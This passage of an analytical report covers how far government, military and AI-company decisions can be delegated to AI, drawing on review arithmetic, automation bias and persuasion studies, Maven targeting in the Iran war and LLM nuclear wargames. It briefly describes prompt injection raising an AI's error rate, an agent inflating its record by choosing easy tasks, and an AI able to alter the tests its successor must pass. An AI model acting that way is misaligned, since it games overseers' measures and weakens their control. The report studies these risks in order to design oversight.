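
Better technology can change the answers to most of these questions. It cannot settle whether a decision needs an answerable person.

### Four ways to combine them

The Human–AI Integration Framework (HAIF), a scheme for office teams that work with AI, gives the most explicit rules (Bara, 2026). The team rates each task on four scales: how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has done this type of task so far. A matrix turns the ratings into a tier.

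| Tier | What the AI does | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| AI-restricted | Nothing | Not applicable |
| 1. Assisted | Helps a person who does the work | Everything, in the course of the work |
| 2. Supervised | Produces the output | Everything, before anyone uses it |
| 3. Monitored | Produces output that takes effect | A sample afterwards, 20% at first |
| 4. Bounded | Acts by itself within set limits | Exceptions, with periodic audits |

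Tiers 1 and 2 are advisory, and delegation starts at tier 3. The harm an error could cause limits the tier a task can reach. A well-defined, easily verified task with a long, good track record can reach tier 4 if errors would do little harm, but only tier 2 if they would have serious legal, financial or safety consequences. If an error would be serious and the task is poorly defined or hard to verify, the team does not use AI for it at all.

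*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from the MIT business research centre CISR, rates decisions on only two scales, ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unclear the answer remains given the data. Risk covers the consequences of a mistake and how hard they are to reverse. Companies automate decisions that are low on both. When only the risk is high, the AI acts within strict limits and people handle exceptions. One New Zealand, a telecommunications company, lets AI agents upgrade customers' plans this way, under an absolute rule that they must never get a price wrong. When only the ambiguity is high, people experiment with AI and choose from what it produces. When both are high, people lead and AI supports them.

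These two schemes lead to opposite conclusions about the decisions central to staged deployment. A treaty, for example, is ambiguous, consequential and hard to evaluate. Under MIT CISR's matrix, AI would gather information and set out options for the leaders who decide, whereas a team following HAIF would not use AI at all. HAIF's rule protects leaders from fluent advice that nobody can check, but it also excludes useful work such as finding contradictory clauses, which a lawyer could confirm in minutes.

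Tomašev and colleagues offer a way around this problem. They list eleven characteristics of tasks without a matrix to combine them, but they would delegate a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely. Otherwise, they would keep splitting it until the parts can be checked. The lawyer's question about contradictory clauses passes this test, but no amount of splitting makes it possible to check whether the treaty serves the country, so people keep that judgement. The researchers would give an agent standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but permission for only one task at a time in high-stakes areas, with human approval where appropriate. They also treat dependence on a few models, which they call "cognitive monoculture", as a separate danger.

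Diane Hoffmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, thinks existing federal assessments skip the first question, whether to use AI for a decision at all. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*, she proposes five inquiries. An agency would ask who could be harmed, what kind of decision it is and how much it depends on values, what the technology can do and how it fails, what role people play, and what the law requires. If the agency still wants to use AI for a high-impact decision, Hoffmann thinks it should seek public comment. She doesn't weight the inquiries, so two agencies could agree on all five answers and still choose differently.

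Neither HAIF nor MIT CISR's matrix rates how long a decision can wait. A ministry that classed suspending an account as high-risk under HAIF would need a person's approval to do it, even at three in the morning while an intruder was copying its files. Both schemes come from ordinary office work. MIT CISR interviewed 27 executives at nine companies, and Bara leaves field tests to later research, so there is no evidence yet that either scheme improves government decisions.

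### Earning more authority

Under HAIF, an AI's rating for proven performance can rise only through evidence from lower tiers. A system that is new to a type of task starts as "unproven", however well it performs other tasks. For example, a record of summarising ten thousand intelligence reports does not give a model authority to refuse benefits.

Bara recommends at least three work cycles before a task moves from tier 1 to tier 2, five more before tier 3 and eight more before tier 4. In each period the error rate must stay below a set threshold, with no critical errors. With two-week cycles, reaching tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. A single critical error returns the task to a lower tier at once, and any member of the team can trigger the change. Demotion is deliberately much faster than promotion because Bara expects pressure for productivity to push teams towards too much delegation.

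The number of checked cases matters more as evidence than the number of cycles or weeks, though. Five cycles of ten cases each give 50 cases, and even if all 50 are correct, the team can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%.

The cases also have to be representative. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An office can cause the same distortion by accident if it sends every difficult file to its staff and then expands the AI's role based on its results with the easy ones.

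Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, would require new tests at every boundary of an agent's authority whenever the underlying model changes. If a ministry replaces its model every few months, these tests may interrupt the system's progress through the stages so often that it never completes 32 weeks. The ministry can save time by testing the new model on old cases with known answers, but it still needs some new cases because circumstances also change.

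### When a reviewer improves accuracy

A common response to serious risk is to add a human reviewer. Whether this makes decisions more accurate depends on three rates. Take a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one:

- *e* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong.
- *r* is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects.
- *o* is the share of right answers that the reviewer overturns.

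After the review, the remaining errors are the wrong answers that the reviewer missed and the right answers that the reviewer spoiled:

error rate after review = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)o

Review helps only if this is smaller than e. That requires er to be greater than (1 − e)o, which is the same as:

r/o > (1 − e)/e

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. The table applies the formula to 10,000 decisions, using invented numbers and a reviewer who overturns 2% of right answers.

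| AI's error rate | Wrong answers the reviewer rejects | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 (5.4%) |
| 5% | 60% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 (3.9%) |
| 1% | 60% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 (2.4%) |

The same reviewer who reduces the weaker AI's errors more than doubles the stronger AI's, because the stronger AI makes few mistakes to correct and gives many right answers that the reviewer might wrongly change. Once the AI's error rate falls below about 2%, this reviewer would add more errors than they removed, even if they caught every mistake the AI made.

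Real reviewers can be worse than this at telling errors from correct outputs. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI's assessments of teaching videos and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If reviewers with these rates reversed a yes-or-no decision every time they objected, they would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gives a direct example of human judgment lowering accuracy, in which people guided by a lie-detection model with 90% accuracy reached only 76%.

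One remedy is to send reviewers only the cases where the AI has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of 122 such items, or 62%. At that error rate, a reviewer has more wrong answers to fix than right ones to change by mistake. The AI's confident mistakes still get through, so someone also has to check a random sample of the other cases.

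Time is a separate reason to stop checking, even for reviewers who never spoil a right answer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives the error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile:

break-even error rate = time to find an error ÷ (cost of missing it − cost of fixing it)

All three quantities are in minutes, and the time to find an error is an average over errors that are actually present. If the quantities are 5, 600 and 10, the break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below that, an office needs 352 checked cases with no errors. If the figure for a missed error is 60,000 minutes instead of 600, the office needs about 36,000 such cases. So the more harm an error can do, the longer people have to keep checking before they can justify stopping.

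Reviewers may also check less as they come to trust a system, which lowers *r*. Lijo tested this with an AI as the reviewer. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, and in none when it had the true rate. An institution that uses one AI to check another therefore has the same problem if it overstates the system's reliability to the checker.

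### The case for reviewing accurate AI

As AI improves, accuracy on ordinary cases becomes a weaker reason for human review. The case for review has to depend more on legitimacy and on the risk of rare disasters and tampering.

The formula shows that keeping the answerable person whom Engin and colleagues require for core decisions can increase errors. In the last row of the table, review adds 138 errors in every 10,000 decisions, and each could be a person wrongly refused help. Supporters of the Non-Delegable Core have to accept these added errors or find a better way to review.

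A second opinion can help a great deal. Suppose a reviewer may overturn the AI only if a colleague independently agrees, and both have the rates in the last row. Together they reject 36% of the wrong answers and overturn just 0.04% of the right ones. This leaves 64 of the AI's 100 errors and adds about four new ones, for a total of 68. The colleague has to read only the 258 files that the first reviewer wanted to change. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a misleading file may fool both people. If the AI's error rate fell below about 0.1%, even this arrangement would make decisions less accurate than the AI alone.

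The formula also counts every error equally, which is wrong for decisions where one kind of mistake is much worse. If wrongly approving a dangerous action does *k* times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, then reviewing the AI's recommendations to approve reduces total harm when k × e × r is greater than (1 − e) × o. For an AI that errs in 1% of its approvals and the reviewer in the last row, *k* must be above 3.3. A commander who stops many justified strikes may therefore do more good than harm by preventing a few that would have killed civilians.

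Tampering matters because an attacker can change *e*. A system that made one mistake in 10,000 cases last year may make thousands in a day if someone alters its data or hides instructions in the documents it reads. Reviewers who almost never find a mistake may be slow to notice the increase, so an institution has to test them with planted errors, as Bara suggests for established teams.

### Six functions

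An institution can apply the criteria in a fixed order. It first asks whether someone must be answerable for the decision, because no test result will change that. It then identifies which parts of the decision someone can check. For those parts, it sets the highest level of authority the system could have, based on how much harm an error would do and how likely it is that the error could be undone. It then considers whether there is time for a person to act first, and uses the system's record on that task to decide how much of that authority to grant. Finally, it asks what would happen if the same fault affected every case, and limits how many cases the system may handle before someone looks at the results.

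The views in the debate would still sort functions differently. Engin and colleagues discuss benefit refusals, but most of the other entries in this table apply a view's general principle to a new case.

| Function | Early access for a few | Adviser for good | Adviser as a stage | Non-Delegable Core | Delegate where AI is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | Good case: few users, high stakes | AI may do it | AI may do it from the start | Outside the core | Yes, if AI beats analysts in tests |
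| Refusing a benefit | Weak case: needs too many copies | Official decides | Delegate after a long record, with appeals | Official decides | Yes, if AI does less harm through errors |
| Isolating an attacked network | Strong case: attackers will soon have similar tools | Officer decides | Delegate early for single accounts | Mostly outside the core | Yes, where delay does more harm |
| Approving a strike | Weak case: no record yet | Commander decides | Among the last to delegate | Commander decides | Missile defence, but little evidence for the rest |
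| Choosing the next laboratory experiment | Strong case if results are checkable | Scientist decides | Delegate early if safe and cheap | Outside, unless dangerous | Yes, where results show which choices were good |
| Starting the training of a successor AI | Useful for study, not for deciding | People decide | Last, after strict tests | Probably inside the core | No: too few cases to compare |

AI may summarise intelligence under every view, but the task is riskier than that agreement suggests. A president who reads only the summary cannot see what was left out, so analysts should compare a random sample of summaries with the original reports. In science, a poor choice of experiment usually wastes some time and materials, and the result soon reveals the mistake. But in work with dangerous pathogens, one mistake could cause harm beyond the laboratory.

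Approving a strike is graver than refusing a benefit but easier to sort. An error kills people and can't be undone, and outside missile defence a commander often has time to review the decision, all of which weighs against delegating it. Benefits decisions are harder to sort because the criteria conflict, even though the evidence is good. Training successor AI systems is also harder because the people who must decide have very little evidence, though most of the criteria agree.

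### Refusing a benefit

Several features of benefit claims favour delegating the decisions to AI. The law often sets clear conditions, an official can check the documents, and an office handles enough claims to measure the error rate. But a family wrongly refused benefits may lose its home before an appeal succeeds, and one fault in the system can affect every claimant.

Automated systems have a poor record so far in handling public benefits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, California's employment department bought an AI system to detect fraudulent claims. *To AI or Not to AI*, a guide for public agencies by Srinivasan and Laird (2025), reports that the department invalidated 1.1 million claims because of this system, although over half of them were genuine. Errors were so common that even a mediocre reviewer would have helped. In 2023, American states rechecked who qualified for Medicaid,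 the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Hoffmann reports that programming errors, flawed data and weak oversight led to hundreds of thousands of improper removals, even though the software followed explicit rules and was easier to audit than a language model.

Appeals alone cannot measure such errors. Patients suing the insurer UnitedHealth allege that its AI had a 90% error rate, because nine in ten appealed denials were reversed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower. But many people who were wrongly denied may never have appealed. Measuring the true rate would require checking a random sample of all denials.

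An office can reduce the conflict by treating approvals and refusals differently. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims and the AI finds that 8,000 clearly qualify. The office could pay those at once and have officials decide the other 2,000. At half an hour each, that takes 1,000 hours instead of 5,000, and nobody loses support without a person's decision. The office would still need to sample the approvals for fraud. A strict reading of the Non-Delegable Core would rule out even the automatic approvals, though its reasons apply much less to someone who gets what they asked for.

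Supporters of delegation can reply that people with weaker claims deserve accuracy too. If officials wrongly refuse 5% of eligible claimants in this group and the AI would wrongly refuse 1%, keeping the officials means four more wrongful refusals for every hundred eligible claimants. One answer is to have the official decide with the AI's help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant made people 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster at checking legal requirements in cases where a court may rule because the defendant has not responded. But the comparison was with people working without AI, so it does not show that people with AI help would beat a good AI working alone.

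The best dividing line is probably between kinds of refusal. If a claimant's verified income is above a fixed limit, an automatic refusal may be acceptable, provided that there is a quick appeal to a human and existing payments continue until the appeal is over. An official with enough time and real authority should decide whether an illness prevents someone from working. Without that time and authority, the official is in what Tomašev and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for decisions they don't meaningfully control.

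The office also needs the continuous monitoring that Engin and colleagues call for, because an official who sees one file at a time cannot detect a pattern that disadvantages a group.

### Starting the training of a successor AI

When an AI company considers training a more capable model, its current AI may be the best source of advice on how to do it. That AI may also have written much of the code and run many of the safety tests. If a flaw makes it overlook a certain danger, the same flaw could affect the design, the tests and the recommendation to go ahead. Asking more copies of the model would add little, because they would probably share the flaw.

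A track record cannot settle the matter either, because there are too few cases and each is different, as with a cabinet's major decisions. HAIF's rules bar AI from serious decisions that nobody can verify. That is probably too strict here, since without AI people might miss dangers that they could have confirmed once alerted to them.

People usually have time to decide whether to start a large training run, though, because the run takes weeks or months and a few days of review add little delay. Starting a run is also partly reversible, since the company can stop it and delete the model. Reversing it becomes much harder once the model has been copied outside the company or has begun to act through other systems. The review therefore has to happen before training and again before anyone uses the model.

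The difference in harm between a wrong start and an unnecessary delay justifies a very cautious reviewer. Suppose 1% of the AI's recommendations to start are wrong, and the human board rejects 60% of the wrong ones but also blocks half of the good ones. The board would make far more mistakes than the AI, but it would still reduce total harm if a wrong start did more than about 83 times as much damage as an unnecessary delay. Someone who thinks a wrong start could be catastrophic will readily accept that ratio, while someone who sees successor models as ordinary products will not. A delay also does more harm if a less careful competitor would use it to get ahead.

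Arora and colleagues divide an agent's possible actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. Their example is a hospital agent that can read patients' charts and draft discharge instructions but can never sign a discharge order. An AI company could let its system run tests and analyse the results by itself, and let it propose a training plan. The system could never start a large run or change the tests its successor must pass, and its accounts would have to lack the permissions to do either.

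Supporters of a planned handover would remove this limit once the AIs had met conditions like those in the Plan A alignment roadmap. But people would have to judge whether the AIs had met them, probably with help from the same AIs. Until people can judge this without that help, a board's refusal to start a run it does not understand is the one safeguard that does not rely on the AI's advice.

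## Whether people who receive AI advice still decide

A board's power to reject an AI's advice protects a company only if the board uses it when the advice is wrong. The same is true of a minister, a benefits official or a military commander. Their signature on an order does not show that they made the decision.

Agreement with AI advice is weak evidence of whether an official still decides, because a careful official will usually agree with a good adviser. Cases where the advice is wrong and the official could have noticed are more useful. An official who follows the advice in those cases has in effect let the machine decide. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

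Many governments have assumed that officials will catch algorithms' mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that they had little basis in evidence, since most research suggested that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors, biases or inflexibility. He also argued that such policies do harm by creating a false sense of security and making vendors and policymakers less accountable when an algorithm hurts someone. Green wrote before today's language models existed, so his conclusion needs checking against newer experiments.

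### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared a person working alone, an AI working alone, and the person working with the AI. Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using 420 papers.

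They report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI help outscores about 70% of people working alone.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
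| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI help improves people's work on average. But on average, an institution that cared only about performance would have done better to find out whether the person or the AI was stronger and let that one work alone.

Automation bias is not necessarily the cause of this shortfall, because reviewers can also replace an AI's right answers with wrong ones. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This suggests that reviewers caused much of the shortfall by overriding good advice. It also gives some support to using AI as an adviser on tasks that people still do better.

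The 2026 figures warrant some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step. Paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so studies that rely on them may understate how much professionals would gain.

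### Cadets and wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias on a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

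In the experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make officials trust AI too readily, although the experiment compared people with different levels of experience and did not train anyone.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI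 was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. The comparable members of the public barely distinguished between well-tested advisers and those still in testing.

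Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the experiment's nine conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it when the AI agreed.

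Aversion to automated advice can still be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice is encouraging, but they could check the AI's answer against a guide. A minister who reads a forecast of a rival's intentions has no such guide. The harder rounds, which hid one feature of the aircraft, were closer to the minister's position, but the researchers left them out of this analysis because participants could not tell whether the AI was right. The experiment also could not measure what people miss when an AI fails to raise an alarm.

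It also doesn't prove that training protects people, because the cadets differed from the public in many ways and did the task three years later, when AI was more familiar. Zerilli and colleagues, summarising decades of research, concluded that automation bias affects experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. They also found some evidence that officials follow an algorithm selectively, when it confirms what they already suspected. A fraud investigator who does this would accept the AI's output when it flags someone they suspect and question it when it clears that person.

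### When the adviser can argue

A language model can give an official a recommendation and also answer the official's doubts about it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that measured how persuasive such conversations are. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

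The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

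The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

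These results do not show that an official would obey an AI adviser. The researchers told the models to persuade, and the participants were online volunteers who risked nothing by changing their minds. An official can consult colleagues and ask for sources. Knowledge may also help people resist persuasion a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 points among less-informed ones.

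The experiments show that an official cannot judge advice by how convincing it feels. This matters most if a developer, an attacker or a fault in training has made the model argue for one side. The persuasive effects fade, but too slowly to help with a decision made the same day. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

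### The Maven targeting system in the Iran war

American commanders relied on AI advice on a very large scale in the air war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video with a yellow box. A user selects a target, compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and can order the strike from the same screen. Language models answer questions about the data and help develop courses of action.

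Maven is advisory in the sense that a person selects the target, though largely from what the software has found and ranked.

Some accounts say that Maven raised the number of targets from fewer than 100 a day to more than 5,000. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* places the higher number in the Iran war and attributes the figures to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who spoke to Wired. Other reports indicate that 5,000 is Maven's capacity. According to GZERO Media (2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS reports that her book on Maven credits image recognition with a tenfold increase in speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Together, those increases would raise 100 targets a day to 5,000.

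American forces struck far fewer targets than that. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said they hit 13,000 in 38 days, or about 342 a day (Breaking Defense, 2026). They hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and after three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor (2026). Manson pointed out in an interview with Tech Policy Press that even the first day's total was not necessarily due to AI.

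The difference between capacity and strikes affects how long people could spend on each target. If 20 reviewers each spend an eight-hour shift only checking targets, together they have 20 × 8 × 60 = 9,600 minutes a day.

| Targets a day | What the number describes | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Reported capacity | 1.9 minutes |
| 1,000 | Strikes in the first 24 hours | 9.6 minutes |
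| 342 | Average strikes over 38 days | 28 minutes |

The staffing figure is an assumption based on exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting team that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Wartime teams may have been much larger, and planners may have checked many targets before the war began. But reviewers also have to look at targets they reject. If they examined five for every one struck, the 28 minutes would fall to less than six. The figure of under two minutes holds only if 20 people review everything the system can produce, and the number of strikes doesn't show that they had to.

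Officials have replied to concerns about Maven by describing who approves a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. In April he repeated that people are always in the loop, according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). Manson said on Texas Public Radio (2026) that his command told her it uses AI to generate "points of interest", a military term for everything that comes before a decision to target. A spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, said in an article carried by Jewish World Review that commanders select targets through a rigorous legal process.

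Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out that process:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike, such as schools.
3. A specialist matches targets with weapons.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
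6. Operations staff issue orders to the units.

Several people can therefore stop a bad strike. But the official statements do not say how long each person spends on a target or how often anyone rejects one. Those two numbers would be much better evidence of whether people still decide than a general assurance. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor. CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting without weakening analysis or judgement, but it cites measurements only of speed and staffing. Manson thinks the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

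A strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab killed 175 people, according to Defense One. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once been part of a neighbouring military base but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One argues that targeting was moving too fast for staff to check the data. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that critics have also blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors in the war.

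Both explanations are possible, but the preliminary findings establish neither. An out-of-date record could have led to the same strike without any AI, and it is unclear whether Maven recommended the school. Extra review time would have helped only if someone had used it to check another source, such as recent satellite images, because the same record would have led to the same wrong answer however long a reviewer studied it.

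### Remedies for over-reliance

An official can judge first, writing down their own answer before seeing the AI's. All participants in the aircraft experiments did this, so we cannot tell from the results whether it helped. Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, researchers' term for a design that makes people stop and think. Zerilli and colleagues describe cognitive forcing as a proposed way to reduce over-reliance, but warn that users may like a system less the more attention it demands. Judging first also uses up much of the time that AI saves. A cabinet could easily spare that time for a treaty, and would gain a record of what ministers thought before the AI influenced them, but a targeting team with hundreds of cases a day could judge first only for a sample.

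*Reasons for and against.* In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that explained itself, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory and it concerns average performance. An explanation that makes right advice easier to accept may do the same for wrong advice. Asking for the case against a recommendation is sensible, but the same model would write both sides and could make one weak. Longer answers also contain more claims, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, more claims made the AI more persuasive whether or not they were true. A short list of reasons, each with a source the official can open, would be safer. The evidence for limiting length is fairly direct, since the AI lost about four points of its persuasive effect when the researchers limited the length and speed of its answers.

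Zerilli and colleagues report early evidence from simulated trials that judges rely less on a crime prediction tool when someone tells them how inaccurate it is. The cadets' response to untested advisers is consistent with this. The public's lack of response suggests that people may need training before a warning affects them. An institution can give an honest warning only if it has measured the system's accuracy on that task.

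An advisory arrangement depends on reviewers catching the AI's errors. An office can measure this by planting errors and counting how many reviewers catch, but small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Planting 100 errors for each reviewer at one a week would take almost two years, so the office would have to pool results across a team. Someone must also remove the planted errors before they take effect. For military strikes, that probably means testing reviewers in exercises or on a copy of the real target list. A high score shows only that reviewers can catch the kinds of error the office thought to plant, which may not include an out-of-date record like the one for the Minab school.

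The argument for capping reviewers' workload is based more on arithmetic than on experiments. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 20 reviewers can handle 320 targets a day, and any more have to wait. Checking the 1,000 targets of the war's first day would have taken 63 reviewers. A cap forces a commander who cannot find enough reviewers to choose openly between striking fewer targets and checking each one less. Otherwise, the checks can become shorter without anyone deciding that they should.

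A record of overrides shows whether officials ever reject the AI's advice. Zerilli and colleagues found that making people accountable for their decisions seems to reduce automation bias, which supports keeping such a record. But the number of overrides alone is hard to interpret. If officials reject 1% of recommendations, the system may be very accurate or the officials may have stopped reading them. Checking whether officials catch deliberately planted errors can help distinguish the two. Keeping a record can also encourage officials to agree if only rejections require a written explanation, because agreeing is then easier. An office can avoid this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals.

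Dividing the work differently may improve accuracy more than any of these checks. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI together did better, relative both to people alone and to the better of the two, when they handled different parts of a task. This finding is also exploratory, but it fits Zerilli and colleagues' advice to give each part to whichever side is clearly better at it and to stop people from interfering with the machine's part. In targeting, software might count the vehicles at a site while an analyst confirms from recent images that the site is still military. The count would then be delegated to the software, even if a commander signs the final order.

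Green's review suggests that if an agency relies on human oversight to justify using an AI system, it should first have to show that its reviewers can catch the system's errors under normal working conditions. If they miss most planted errors even with enough time, their approval is not a safeguard. The agency then has to either stop using the advice for that decision, or admit that it has delegated the decision and meet the stricter conditions for delegation.

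## Whether the advice is sound and the system keeps to its role

If officials often miss an adviser's mistakes, the quality of the advice matters a great deal. Crises are too rare for a foreign ministry to measure this from its own record, so researchers test language models on invented crises and record their choices. These tests can show how readily a model chooses force, whether it gives the same answer twice, and which details change its answer, but they cannot show that a choice was right.

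### Models in charge of countries

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test that several later ones build on. Eight imaginary countries, all controlled by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a neutral start, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

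All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear actions made up 0.21% of its choices there, which came to 1.2 per simulation because each simulation involved hundreds of choices. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions in any situation. A version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm chose them about 7% of the time. All these models are now obsolete, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

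Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash took the parts of two rival leaders, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each leader declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

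Each model played 14 times, counting its game against its own copy twice. The table shows how often it reached each level. Tactical weapons are for use on the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
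| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both through the accident rule |

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. Without one, it reached tactical nuclear use in one of six attempts and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it did so in all eight and won six of them. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it was very restrained, perhaps too restrained.

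No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing. The rules may partly explain this, because territory went to whichever side escalated further. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident of every pattern, and that the games with deadlines had different storylines from those without.

### From playing a leader to advising one

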